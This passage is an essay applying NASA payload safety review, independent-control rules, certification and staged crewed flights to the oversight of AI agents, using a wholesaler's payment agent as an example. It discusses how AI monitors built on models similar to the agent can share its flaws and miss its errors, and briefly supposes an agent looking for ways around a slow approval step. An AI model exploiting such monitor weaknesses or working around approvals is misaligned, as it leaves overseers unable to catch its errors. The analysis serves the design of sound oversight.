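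A bank, a program and a person are not independent checks if the approved list, the order records and the phone numbers all come from the supplier database, which the agent can edit. Suppose the agent confuses Hartley Foods with Hartley Fruits and merges their records. That night, the bank's list updates. The accounting software finds a matching order under the merged name. The clerk phones Hartley Fruits, which truthfully confirms its own account number, and approves a payment that Hartley Foods should have received.

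A single mistake has defeated all three controls, so they are not independent by NASA's definition. To separate them, the wholesaler could have the bank keep its own list, which only a staff member can change, and have the clerk take phone numbers from signed contracts.

Controls also have to act in time. NASA calls the time between losing a safeguard and the resulting harm the "time to effect". If a catastrophic hazard takes more than 90 minutes to develop, a check about once per orbit can be enough. A faster hazard may need an immediate alarm or an automatic response. Some bank transfers take only seconds, so an email alert to the clerk would arrive after the money had left. If the bank held large payments until the next morning, the same alert would give the clerk time to cancel them.

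Monitors can also fail. NASA requires tests to show that a monitor's reading changes if it loses its input, so that the crew does not mistake a dead sensor's output for a safe reading. The wholesaler would need the same assurance that an hour without alerts means there were no problems, not that the monitor had failed.

### One in a million, or one in a thousand

Suppose that each of the wholesaler's controls misses 1 wrong payment in 100. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same payment is

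1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each control's misses come from a shared cause, such as the merged supplier record, that defeats all three. The chance of a shared failure is

1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000.

The controls can still fail separately for other reasons. Each does so 9 times in 1,000, so the chance that all three do is 0.009³, or about 7 in 10 million. Adding this to the shared failures leaves the total at about 1 in 1,000. Together, the controls now let through about a thousand times as many wrong payments, although each still catches 99% of them.

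If a large company's agents attempted 1,000 wrong payments a year, three independent controls would let one through about once in a thousand years. With the shared cause, one would get through every year. A fourth control would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too. Halving the share of common-cause failures would halve the losses. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, and the real share could be much larger.

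More controls also cause more delays. If each of the three wrongly stops 1 good payment in 100, together they stop about 3 in 100. Late invoices might be acceptable for the sake of safety, but late wages would be less acceptable.

A method that counts failures is hard to apply to software because a design defect is present in every copy. Hodson and colleagues write mainly about physical faults, such as wear or radiation damage, which tend to affect one computer at a time. When the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996, its backup navigation unit had already shut down for the same reason as the main one. In 2014, a fault shut down a server in Britain's air traffic control system. A backup server would have helped if the fault had been a burned-out power supply, but it ran identical software and shut down too, which disrupted up to 1,900 flights.

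### When the agent and its monitor are similar models

A company can use one AI model to check another's work. If both come from the same developer, or are the same model with different instructions, they may share a flaw, as the two air traffic servers did.

Suppose testers slip errors into a set of payments and the monitor misses only 1 in 100. That result may be a poor guide to how well the monitor catches errors the agent makes by itself. If the agent confused the two Hartleys because of how its model handles similar names, a monitor built on the same model may confuse them too. It might miss half of such errors, fifty times the rate in the test. A buyer should therefore find out what share of the agent's real mistakes a monitor catches before relying on it.

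A commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is more hopeful about redundancy. The commenter suggests that if 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre behave well, the problem starts to resemble building reliable institutions from unreliable people, which humans know something about. But copies of one model have the same training, so a situation that misleads one could mislead thousands, whereas people in an institution have different upbringings and weaknesses.

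A monitor from another company should be more independent, although developers train their models on much of the same public text. A short program that refuses any payment over £5,000 is more independent still, because it doesn't interpret invoices and so cannot misread them. However, a similar model can follow complicated work that such a program cannot assess. The wholesaler could reasonably use one, but it should count all the checks that depend on similar models as one control, just as NASA normally counts a computer as one control.

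### Grades based on autonomy and permissions

One current proposal grades agents by their autonomy, on a five-level scale that the AI Agent Index also uses. As autonomy rises, the user's role shifts from operator to observer. The scale's designers argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, and they have suggested "autonomy certificates" that would cap the level at which an agent may operate.

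Such a cap would be easy to explain to users, but it would not measure harm. An agent that sorts holiday photos while its owner sleeps has a high level of autonomy. A payment agent that waits for approval before each transfer has a lower level, but it could do far more damage if a clerk approved the wrong request.

The US military's standard for system safety avoids this problem by considering both the software's autonomy and the severity of the hazard. Its highest category of control is for software that can act on dangerous hardware before anyone has time to intervene. Lower categories cover software that leaves time for a person or an independent system to step in, that needs someone else to complete a command, or that only provides information. The more control the software has and the worse the possible harm, the more scrutiny it needs. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a guide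 to protecting the public from computer failures in commercial spaceflight, includes these categories alongside its own grades of severity.

An agent's permissions would be a good starting point for grading its hazard because a company can look them up. An agent that can only read a database can still leak the data but can't corrupt it. Permission to make changes that staff can undo is more serious, and permission to send money or delete the only copy of something is even more serious. Reviewers would then grade the worst result for that business and consider how quickly someone could intervene. OpenAI's dots already let users decide what an agent may do without asking, so much of the information exists, but users can't tell from a list of settings which ones need three controls.

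### Can anyone grade a system without a specification?

Hodson and colleagues define a failure as a gap between what a component does and what an agreed specification requires. An agent with broad goals has no complete specification, so it is hard to say when it has failed and harder to list the ways it might fail. A critic could fairly object that the station's method requires knowledge that AI developers do not have.

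The comments on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* raise a related problem with testing. One commenter suggests that high reliability on narrow tasks could be a large part of the solution. In reply, the post's author compares AI with a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry, indoor track but might hardly work at all at high speed in cold rain. The author accepts that language models can become very reliable at a particular task and setting, but points out that they sometimes go wrong in strange situations. Engineers can predict performance in new conditions only if they understand the system deeply, and nobody yet understands these models that well.

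The objection is strong against any attempt to predict how an agent will behave, but grading its hazards does not require such a prediction. NASA's toxicologists do not need to know how a bottle might break, because they assume that all the liquid is already in the cabin. Reviewers could likewise assume that an agent uses each of its permissions in the most harmful way. Hodson and colleagues similarly recommend that designers of spacecraft electronics assume no limit on how a failed component behaves unless NASA agrees to one. They criticise designers who consider components that stop working but overlook those that switch something on at the wrong moment.

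On this approach, only the controls, not the agent, need an exact specification. The bank can test a requirement such as "no transfer above £5,000" whatever the agent was trying to do.

The approach depends on the controls holding, and a more capable model may defeat a control that stopped its predecessor. NASA has a similar concern about chemicals. An acid can eat through a container that would hold water for years, so builders have to show that each barrier is compatible with its contents. After the incidents at OpenAI in July, developers should not assume that restrictions tested with one model will contain the next. They should retest the controls after every upgrade, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

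Broad permissions also make an agent hard to grade. The amount of corrosive liquid in the syringe limits the harm it can do, but an agent with email and a web browser has no such obvious limit. If reviewers assume the worst they can imagine, they will grade every such agent as catastrophic, and the grades will stop being useful. NASA considers only "credible" failures, but people can disagree about which failures are credible, and Hodson and colleagues avoid the word "credibility" because people abuse it so easily. Companies can create a limit by restricting whom an agent may email or which websites it may use, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

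That drawback grows as tasks become more ambitious. The wholesaler can list every supplier its agent may pay, but it could not write such a list for an agent whose job was to find new suppliers, negotiate with them and open a branch in another country.

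## Who can stop a flight, and could anyone hold that power over an AI release?

A wholesaler that grades its own agent has a reason to be lenient, because every extra control costs money. The builder of a space station experiment has the same reason, so a NASA safety review panel checks the builder's work, and the experiment cannot fly until the panel is satisfied.

Fodroci and Schwartz's *Quo Vadis Payload Safety?* traces the panel back to Skylab, the American station that housed crews in 1973 and 1974. A small team of safety engineers travelled to each centre that was developing a Skylab experiment and attended every design review. They had no written safety requirements for experiments and relied on their own judgement. That suited a short programme with a fixed list of experiments. The space shuttle would carry an open-ended series of payloads, many from paying customers abroad, so NASA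 set up a central panel in Houston and required the builders to travel there. The panel first met in June 1977.

### Four phases and a signature

NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015) describes up to four reviews, which run alongside the design work. At the phase 0 review, the university that wants to preserve plant roots with a corrosive liquid has little more than a sketch. It describes the experiment and lists the hazards it can foresee, focusing mostly on parts that store or release energy. This review is optional, but it can keep a builder from designing around a material that NASA would never allow on board.

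For phase I, the university has a preliminary design and writes a report on each hazard. The report lists what could cause the harm, which control deals with each cause, and how the university will verify that the control works. If a degraded seal could cause a leak, the control might be a second seal made of a different rubber, and the verification might be a pressure test. A reviewer can trace each test back to the hazard it addresses.

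By phase II the detailed design is complete. The university updates its reports, settles its test methods and submits a record of test failures and accidents. It also identifies any safety rule it expects to break. Phase III covers the equipment as built, with the test results. The university's project manager and then the panel's chair sign each hazard report. If a few tests remain, the chair can still sign and enter them in a tracking log, but NASA withholds approval to fly until the university has completed them, except for checks that are part of the normal start-up in orbit.

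The chair can approve a report, approve it with agreed changes, or defer it until the university has answered the panel's questions. The panel can't dictate a design and must accept any that meets the requirements. Its members can't be experts in every field. *A Lean Safety Review Process for Payloads on the International Space Station* (de Luis, 2003) describes how they "drill down" into one or two areas they know well. If the team answers competently, they are more willing to trust its work in other areas; otherwise, they may bring in specialists.

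If the syringe cannot meet one of the safety rules, the university must first try to fix it. If that fails, the university tells the panel immediately and files a noncompliance report. The panel can approve the report itself if some other feature makes the syringe at least as safe as the rule intended. If the syringe would leave the crew at greater risk, the decision goes to the station programme, whose manager is responsible for accepting safety risks. The panel will not approve the hazard report until the programme has signed.

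The programme may also grant only limited approval, which means the university must correct the fault before it flies the syringe again or sends up another of the same series. The university never decides how much extra risk the astronauts should bear, whereas a company that releases an AI agent decides this for its customers and for strangers.

### Flying again, and sharing the work

An experiment that returns to Earth and flies again unchanged gets a shorter review. Before every flight, the university must confirm that the old analysis still applies, report any failures, and check parts that age, such as the seals. A significant redesign, a new hazard, or a change to an approved control or its tests can require another formal phase III review. Equipment already in orbit needs a new assessment if the crew will use it differently or move it to another part of the station, even if the equipment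 itself hasn't changed.

NASA also sorts new payloads by how unusual their hazards are. According to Fodroci and Schwartz, a basic payload has only standard hazards with standard controls. The builder lists these on a form, and the chair usually approves the payload without a formal meeting. An intermediate payload has some unique hazards, but its controls are proven or passive, and it gets one or two formal reviews. A complex payload, which may depend on active controls or on the crew following a procedure, gets three or more.

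These categories later helped NASA share the work with its partners. *Building on the Past*, by Nash, Rehm and colleagues, reports that NASA and Japan held their first joint reviews in November 2009. NASA then allowed Japan's panel to take basic payloads through all the phases, intermediate ones through phase II and complex ones only through phase I. Japan could therefore help with the early design of a complex experiment, while NASA kept the later decisions. Europe's panel had already gained full autonomy in 2007, after its second joint audit, and the audits continued afterwards.

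The NASA panel handled 435 safety packages in the 2009 fiscal year but held only about 110 formal reviews. It dealt with most of the other packages informally.

### What a review costs

De Luis, an engineer on leave from a payload company, estimated the time and labour for three real projects. He had a stake in a lighter process. Some of his figures are projections, and all of them leave out NASA's own labour.

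| Payload | Typical cost of such a project | Length of review | Of which waiting | Builder's labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHERES, small satellites that fly inside the station | $0.5–4 million | 149–186 days | 120 days | 62–149 person-days |
| MACE, a moving structure that could hit the crew | $3–10 million | 298–340 days | 225 days | 166–265 person-days |
| Cell Culture Unit, a reusable laboratory | $8 million or more | 428–506 days | 285 days | 335–528 person-days |

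In every case, waiting took up more than half the time. Some builders had to satisfy another NASA centre before approaching the panel, and that centre often added its own safety margin to the panel's requirements. De Luis calculated that a better process could cut the duration by up to 60% but the labour by no more than 20%. A long review is therefore not necessarily thorough, although thorough review will always take a lot of work.

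### Certifying a vehicle for a mission

Because a crew depends on its vehicle, human rating requires much broader evidence than a payload review. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) lists 23 items for systems such as lunar landers. They include how the crew would survive an emergency in each part of the mission, which mistakes people might make, flight test results, and every rule the programme wants to waive. The programme builds this evidence over five design reviews. In 2021, NASA replaced the formal certification package it had required for these systems with a plan that sets out when each item is due and where reviewers can find it.

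The people who run a programme worry about its budget and launch date, so NASA has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health who can report their concerns independently of the programme. A programme can waive one of the main requirements for a deep-space system only if NASA's chief engineer, safety chief, chief medical officer and the director of Johnson Space Center all agree. The head of the exploration directorate is accountable for accepting the risk, and the agency's associate administrator grants the certification.

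NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) adds a decision before each flight of a capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. The company presents evidence that its capsule is ready, and NASA decides whether to accept it. The final review board includes the company's manager, the managers of NASA's commercial crew and station programmes, the agency's three technical chiefs and the directors of three NASA centres. The directorate that represents the astronauts has a role similar to a technical authority's.

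The chair polls the board but makes the final decision. Anyone in the programme can lodge a formal dissent, and the chair must then take the disputed decision to more senior managers. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organisation present the facts they agree on and their opposing positions. A dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. The managers may still launch, but they must record the objection.

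NASA's power over the company is much firmer. NASA will not certify a flight if the capsule fails to meet the agency's requirements, and it can revoke the capsule's certification if later changes make the risk unacceptable.

In 2010 NASA stopped using the term "human rating" for commercial capsules because it worried people would think a capsule certified for the space station could safely go to the Moon or Mars. A NASA spokesperson told Clark (2010, *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name*) that "the certification is tied to a specific mission". Before each deep-space flight, managers must check that the plan stays within the certified limits and that earlier faults have not undermined the certification. If a change makes the flight riskier for the crew, they recertify only the affected parts.

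NASA's certification also does not carry over to private customers. Ground Based Space Matters' *Space Safety Certifications*, a space law blog post, points out that SpaceX must tell private passengers that the US government has not certified the vehicle, even if NASA has certified that type of capsule for its own astronauts.

### Safety cases and their weaknesses

AI developers have no standard hazard report, and the nearest equivalent is the safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not pay most of the wholesaler's cash to the wrong company". Arguments support the claim and evidence supports the arguments, so a critic can attack any link. The author can choose the arguments, which is useful for a new technology with few agreed controls, but this freedom also makes it easier to write a persuasive case for an unsafe system.

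Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby specialize in critical systems such as aircraft flight control. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly, perhaps covering the model but not the people and equipment around it. They also find too little discussion of which risks are tolerable, and they think current methods lack the theories needed to assure how an AI will behave. They point out that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday methods don't scale up to provide it.

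If an agent makes 1,000 test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million payments without a mistake. The test payments would also have to resemble the real ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby still favour safety cases, but they want a stricter kind, in which the people making the argument actively look for reasons it could be wrong. This improves the document but leaves open who reads it and what happens if the reader is unconvinced.

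### Who can look, who can publish and who can block

NASA distinguishes insight into a company's daily work from oversight, in which NASA has the final say. Outsiders have recently gained a good deal of insight into AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has four embedded assessors.

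The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed a set of these called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to audit against. The White House also has an unpublished framework for testing models.

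Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence? | Who may publish? | Who may block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's payload panel | The panel and its technical experts | Reviewers must protect the builder's trade secrets | The panel's chair and the station programme |
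| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Not yet clear | The companies, because the accord is voluntary |
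| White House testing framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| FRONTIER Act | The proposed regulator | Depends on the final law | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Depends on the final law | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | The proposed regulator | Depends on the final law | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release |

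Unlike NASA's panel, which can stop an experiment without telling the public anything, METR cannot stop a release, though it can tell the public a great deal. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. That slightly overstates METR's authority, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can give the bank orders.

Outside reviewers can still put some pressure on a developer by publishing their findings. In November, METR said that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Few companies give outsiders enough access to make such a criticism. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also shows the limits of publication, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers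 move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. A regulator with access to the redacted evidence and the power to act on it would not need to publish it.

METR's position also resembles that of the Skylab engineers, who knew each project well but could not have kept up with the shuttle's customers. Six people may be enough to follow one company's most important models, but they could not examine every business that gives one of those models access to its bank account.

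The MONITOR Act comes closest to NASA's approach, because the model would stay unreleased until the government approved it. By contrast, under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If the evidence were incomplete, NASA's panel would keep an experiment on the ground, but under Anthropic's bill the model would go on sale. With AI the evidence will often be incomplete, so who has the burden of proof could matter more than the quality of the tests.

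### Could NASA's veto work for AI?

NASA's power over capsules rests partly on being the customer. It buys the seats, its own astronauts sit in them, and it can refuse to fly. An AI company with millions of customers can do without any one of them. But a hospital group or a government department could refuse to buy any agent that had not passed an outside review, and a large enough buyer might get its way. The wholesaler could not force a review this way. The strangers who receive an agent's emails are not customers, so a government would have to use the law to protect them.

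The timetable is a harder problem. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a broad release in 27 days, while the quickest of de Luis's reviews took 149 days. NASA normally asks for documents 45 days before a review meeting. OpenAI presented dots, which run on Astra, on 29 September, so under that rule it would have had to submit the papers for them by 15 August. At that point Astra was still 19 days from release, and OpenAI had not confirmed the model's Critical rating.

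Much of the delay in de Luis's examples was time spent waiting, which a better-staffed panel could reduce. A company could also start the review earlier, as NASA's builders do. Before training ends, reviewers could examine an agent's planned permissions, its monitors and the means of shutting it down. Evidence about the agent's abilities would still come late, as it did with Astra.

Competition makes delay more costly. If Anthropic had to wait for a panel and OpenAI did not, Anthropic might lose customers. SpaceX and Boeing compete too, but both have to satisfy NASA before they can carry its astronauts. A federal veto would likewise apply to all American companies, though it would not delay a foreign rival's release in other countries. Voluntary promises are weaker on this point because a company that keeps its promise may lose business to one that doesn't.

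### One use at a time

Nobody could certify Astra for everything its customers might do with it. NASA does not certify so broadly, and a reviewer of agents need not either. The reviewer could certify an agent to pay suppliers on a list that the customer's staff control, up to £5,000 at a time, if the bank checks each account number independently. Any wholesaler that met those conditions could use the agent without its own panel.

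Common uses with well-understood controls could go through on a standard form, as basic payloads do. A government could also give private evaluators authority gradually, as NASA did with Japan. A new evaluator could approve simple agents but handle only the early stages of review for complex ones. The government would have to audit these evaluators, especially if the AI companies paid them.

The bills in Congress apply mainly to models, which makes sense for dangers that do not depend on the customer, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended computers. A regulator would need a second kind of approval for uses such as the hospital pharmacy, where the danger is an ordinary mistake.

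Certificates of this kind suit agents whose jobs have clear limits. If an agent's job is open-ended, such as finding new suppliers and opening a branch abroad, a reviewer could reject the agent, or split the job into parts and certify it for only some of them. The company buying the agent might reasonably complain that it had lost most of what it wanted.

### When the agent changes after review

Within a day of an agent's approval, the developer may update the model, the customer may connect a new tool, or an employee may rewrite the instructions. Fully reviewing every change would be impossible, so NASA's rules for reflown equipment are a better guide. Under those rules, connecting the agent to a payroll system would count as a change of use and trigger a review. Removing a permission would not trigger one unless the agent needed that permission to stay safe.

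Changes to the instructions are harder to handle. Most are harmless, but an instruction such as "always settle overdue invoices the same day" might encourage the agent to look for ways around a slow approval. The developer could run a fixed set of tests after each such change and send the agent back to the reviewers if the results got worse. This would catch some problems, but only those the tests covered.

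Reviewing only the changes would not be enough for a new model. Engineers who replace a capsule's valve can usually work out which other parts it affects, but retraining a model may improve its arithmetic and also change how it responds to a refused request, and developers have no drawing that shows the connection. The analysis of the agent's permissions would still be valid, but the tests of its behaviour and barriers would have to start again.

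NASA expects the builder to report any change that may affect safety, and the panel's chair then decides whether the change needs another formal review. AI companies could report changes to an outside reviewer in the same way. The weakness is that the builder first decides which changes to report, and a company that releases something new every few weeks has an incentive to call most changes minor.

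### The case against a veto

Delaying a release can also do harm. If an agent could catch dosing errors in a pharmacy, patients would suffer from the errors it missed while awaiting approval. Security fixes might be delayed too. In emergencies, NASA gives the flight director authority over safety problems as they arise in orbit, and the director can ask the panel for advice. An AI regulator would need a similar exception, which should cover repairs and new restrictions but not new abilities.

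A veto would probably also favour large companies. If a day's work costs $1,000, then by de Luis's lowest estimates the review of a $500,000 payload would cost its builder $62,000, or about 12% of the budget. The review of a complex $8 million payload would cost $335,000, or about 4%. An AI review would likewise take a far larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's, and an established company might welcome a rule that kept new rivals out. Overlapping reviews would add to the burden, as they did at NASA. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a company might have to satisfy both a state and the federal regulator. Simpler reviews for low-risk agents would help start-ups, but not those releasing frontier models.

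NASA's experience gives some support to the objection to secret rules. Its payload panel at first let builders design as they wished, then judged the results. Builders kept returning with new designs that the panel also rejected, a pattern people at NASA called the "bring me a rock" syndrome. For example, designers of electrical equipment wanted large fuses and circuit breakers that would not cut the power by mistake, while the panel wanted small ones that would prevent a fire. The panel eventually published its interpretations of the rules, but Fodroci and Schwartz note that it had often used them internally for years before builders could read them.

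The unpublished White House framework could cause the same frustration if officials used it to hold up releases. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether officials were being more lenient with a favoured company. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train a model on published test questions, and a published hacking test might teach people how to hack. But a driving examiner can keep the route secret while everyone knows that running a red light means failing. The White House could likewise publish what a model must not do, who decides and how a company can appeal, and keep only the test questions secret.

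## How is exposure to unproven spacecraft limited, and could exposure to agents be limited too?

A safety panel works from drawings, calculations and ground tests, so it may not foresee every way a new spacecraft could fail. NASA therefore limits how many people a failure could kill while engineers learn how the vehicle behaves. It usually flies the vehicle first without a crew, then with a small test crew, and then with astronauts who have other work to do in orbit.

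### From an empty capsule to a routine crew

SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts to the space station since 2020, took these steps in the usual order.

| Date | Step | People aboard | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2015 | Pad abort test | 0 | The capsule's engines can pull it away from a rocket that is still on the ground |
| 2–8 March 2019 | Demo-1 | 0 | The capsule can reach the station, dock by itself and come home |
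| 19 January 2020 | In-flight abort test | 0 | The capsule can escape from a rocket that is climbing fast through the atmosphere |
| 30 May–2 August 2020 | Demo-2 | 2 | Test pilots can live in the capsule, fly it by hand and return safely |
| From 15 November 2020 | Crew-1, the first routine mission | 4 | The system can support a full crew and stay docked for nearly six months |

SpaceX already had experience with an earlier cargo version of Dragon, which had been delivering supplies since 2012. NASA also wanted the Falcon 9 rocket to fly at least seven times in a fixed configuration before astronauts boarded it. An AI company that updates its agent every few weeks would have to restart such a count each time.

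Demo-1 carried no crew, but three people were aboard the station it was approaching. Russia's space agency worried that a computer failure could send the capsule into the station. It agreed to the docking after the partners added precautions, including keeping the station's crew ready to reach their Soyuz capsule.

The flight went well, but it never used the engines that would carry the capsule away from a failing rocket. Six weeks after the capsule returned, it exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire those engines. Propellant had leaked through a valve into a high-pressure line, and when the system started, the pressure drove the propellant into a titanium part, which caught fire. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until the system starts.

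A successful flight is evidence only about the parts it used. Similarly, if an agent issues no refunds during a month's trial, the trial provides no evidence about how it handles them.

Demo-2 also revealed more heat shield wear than expected around the points where the capsule joins the section behind it. SpaceX strengthened those points, and NASA certified the system for regular missions on 10 November, five days before Crew-1 lifted off.

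### Ways out when something fails

Some dangers remain after a vehicle has passed every gate. Soyuz had been carrying crews for 51 years when one of its rockets broke up in October 2018, about two minutes after launch. The abort system pulled the capsule clear, and both men aboard landed unhurt.

Once a crew reaches the station, the docked capsule serves as a lifeboat, so each person normally has a seat home. A crew on China's station lost this protection in November 2025, after debris apparently cracked a window in a docked capsule. The three astronauts due to leave took the newer capsule that had just brought their replacements, which left the replacements with no sound way home until an empty capsule arrived 11 days later.

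A second type of vehicle protects against a design flaw that could ground every copy of the first. When NASA decided in 2024 that Boeing's Starliner was too risky to carry its two test pilots home, the pilots could wait for a Dragon. The United States and Russia also trade seats on each other's capsules so that, if one type stops flying, each country still has someone aboard the station who knows how to run its part.

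Private missions that fly alone have no docked lifeboat. *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulatory Framework* (Koller, Patel and colleagues, 2022) recommended that the US government develop a strategy for rescuing people in space.

A business that relies on an agent needs fallbacks too. For the food wholesaler, an overnight hold on large payments works like an abort system, because staff can act before the money leaves. A clerk who can still pay suppliers by hand would be the lifeboat. The clerk has to practise, because after a year of watching the agent do the work, they may forget how to handle a disputed invoice. A backup agent built on another company's model would correspond to the second type of vehicle.

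Such backups cost money and look wasteful until something breaks. They would matter most if a developer had to withdraw a popular model. Most leading agents run on models from the same three companies, so many businesses could lose their agents at once and all be relying on the same backup.

### When NASA skipped a step

The space shuttle carried two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen, on its first trip to orbit in April 1981. Pilots had glided a prototype down to a runway in 1977, but nobody had flown the engines, boosters and heat-resistant tiles together. NASA had designed the shuttle around its pilots, and flying it without them would have required changes. The Soviet shuttle Buran made its first flight without a crew in 1988, orbiting the Earth and landing itself.

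NASA did keep some limits. The first four shuttle flights carried only two people each, and both had ejection seats, though Crippen later doubted that anyone could survive ejecting through the boosters' exhaust. On the first launch, the boosters produced a stronger pressure wave than engineers had predicted, and the shuttle lost some tiles, but the crew landed safely. From the fifth flight, NASA flew larger crews without working ejection seats.

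Apollo 8 was a bolder exception. On the second uncrewed flight of the Saturn V, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. The next Saturn V carried three men to the Moon that December. NASA had planned to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit instead, but the lander was late, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would send people around the Moon first.

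NASA had some grounds for confidence, since engineers had found the causes of the faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and a crew had tried out the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October on a smaller rocket. But without a lander, the astronauts depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. When an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 sixteen months later, the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat.

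The success of both flights does not show that the risks were small, because a gamble that fails one time in ten usually succeeds. Apollo 8 is still a better model for an AI company in a hurry than simply skipping a stage. A company that wanted to go straight from a staff trial to public release would first have to explain every serious failure in the trial and test the fixes. It should also work out which backups its customers would lack.

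### One new danger at a time

NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, spreads the new risks across several missions. Artemis I sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon in late 2022, on the first flight of a new rocket. The heat shield protected the capsule during re-entry but lost chunks of charred material because gas had built up inside it.

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. It was the spacecraft's first flight with people and a complete life-support system, but the crew did not land, dock or enter lunar orbit. They first spent about a day circling the Earth, where they could have come home quickly if the life support had failed. They then took a path that would swing them around the Moon and back even without the main engine. NASA kept the same kind of heat shield but changed the re-entry path to reduce damage to it.

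NASA originally planned to land Artemis III on the Moon, in a mission that would have combined Orion's first docking with a lander, the first use of the lander by a crew and the first moonwalks in a new spacesuit. Under the plan NASA announced in February 2026, Artemis III will instead practise docking with commercial landers in low Earth orbit in 2027, and the landing moves to Artemis IV in 2028. If a docking goes wrong there, the crew are hours from home instead of days.

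An AI developer could separate risks similarly by giving a new model only its predecessor's permissions, then adding more once the model had built up a record. OpenAI in effect did some of this when it released Astra 26 days before it presented its always-on dots. Whether 26 days is long enough depends on how quickly problems are discovered.

### Passengers who sign for the risk

Private passengers in the United States fly under different rules. A company can carry them in a vehicle that the government has not certified as safe for its occupants if it tells them so. It must also describe the known hazards in writing, warn that there may be unknown ones, and give the safety record of its vehicle and of human spaceflight in general. Passengers can ask questions before they sign a consent form.

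The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot do much more for them, because a pause that Congress imposed in 2004 still blocks most new rules on the safety of people aboard. Supporters call the pause a "learning period" in which the industry can gain experience. The FAA can still act against a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*).

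When they wrote, the pause was due to end in October 2023. They advised Congress to let it lapse, give the FAA more resources and keep developing voluntary standards. Congress extended the pause instead, and the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 set the current end date of 1 January 2028.

A learning period makes sense only if someone can tell how much the industry has learned. Ligor and colleagues could not directly assess the companies' safety practices, because the companies treat them as trade secrets. Many of the official measures of progress were too vague to apply, and the people they interviewed struggled to name a point at which the industry would be ready for rules. Without such a point, someone can always argue for another extension. To make better use of the time, Koller and colleagues proposed that companies share safety data with the FAA without fear of punishment.

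Nobody has to give users of an AI agent a record of how often it has caused harm. Better disclosure would help a wholesaler decide whether to trust an agent with its bank account, but it wouldn't help a supplier who loses money when the agent pays the wrong company.

Separate rules protect people on the ground during spaceflight. The pause does not affect these rules, and a company needs an FAA licence to launch even if its passengers have signed consent forms. Letting passengers accept a high risk is easier to defend when the law prevents the company from imposing the same risk on people on the ground. People who receive an agent's emails have no comparable protection.

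### The same steps for AI agents

AI developers already follow a rough version of NASA's sequence. A sandbox test resembles the uncrewed flight because no user depends on the result. The developer's staff then act as test pilots. Vetted customers resemble the first routine crews, who are fewer and better prepared than any paying passengers who may follow. The general public comes last, although OpenAI opened Astra to vetted customers and the public at the same time, with different functions for each.

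The number of people exposed to an AI product can grow much faster than the number exposed to a spacecraft. Dragon flew with no one aboard, then two people, then four, whereas a popular AI product can go from a few thousand employees to millions of customers in a day. A developer could add intermediate stages, such as offering an agent to 1,000 small businesses before 100,000. This would be much easier than building another capsule because the developer can switch accounts on and off centrally.

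A small trial can only find problems that are fairly common. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and 50 testers each give it 20 tasks a day. After ten days they have run 10,000 tasks, and the chance that at least one has gone seriously wrong is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The testers would need about 30 days to raise that chance to 95%. If the developer then released the agent to a million people who each used it as much as a tester did, it would make about 2,000 such mistakes on the first day.

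This assumes that testers notice mistakes as soon as they happen. If mistakes take two months to discover, even a 30-day trial could end with a clean record despite several mistakes. A stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to discover the kind of harm the developer is worried about.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

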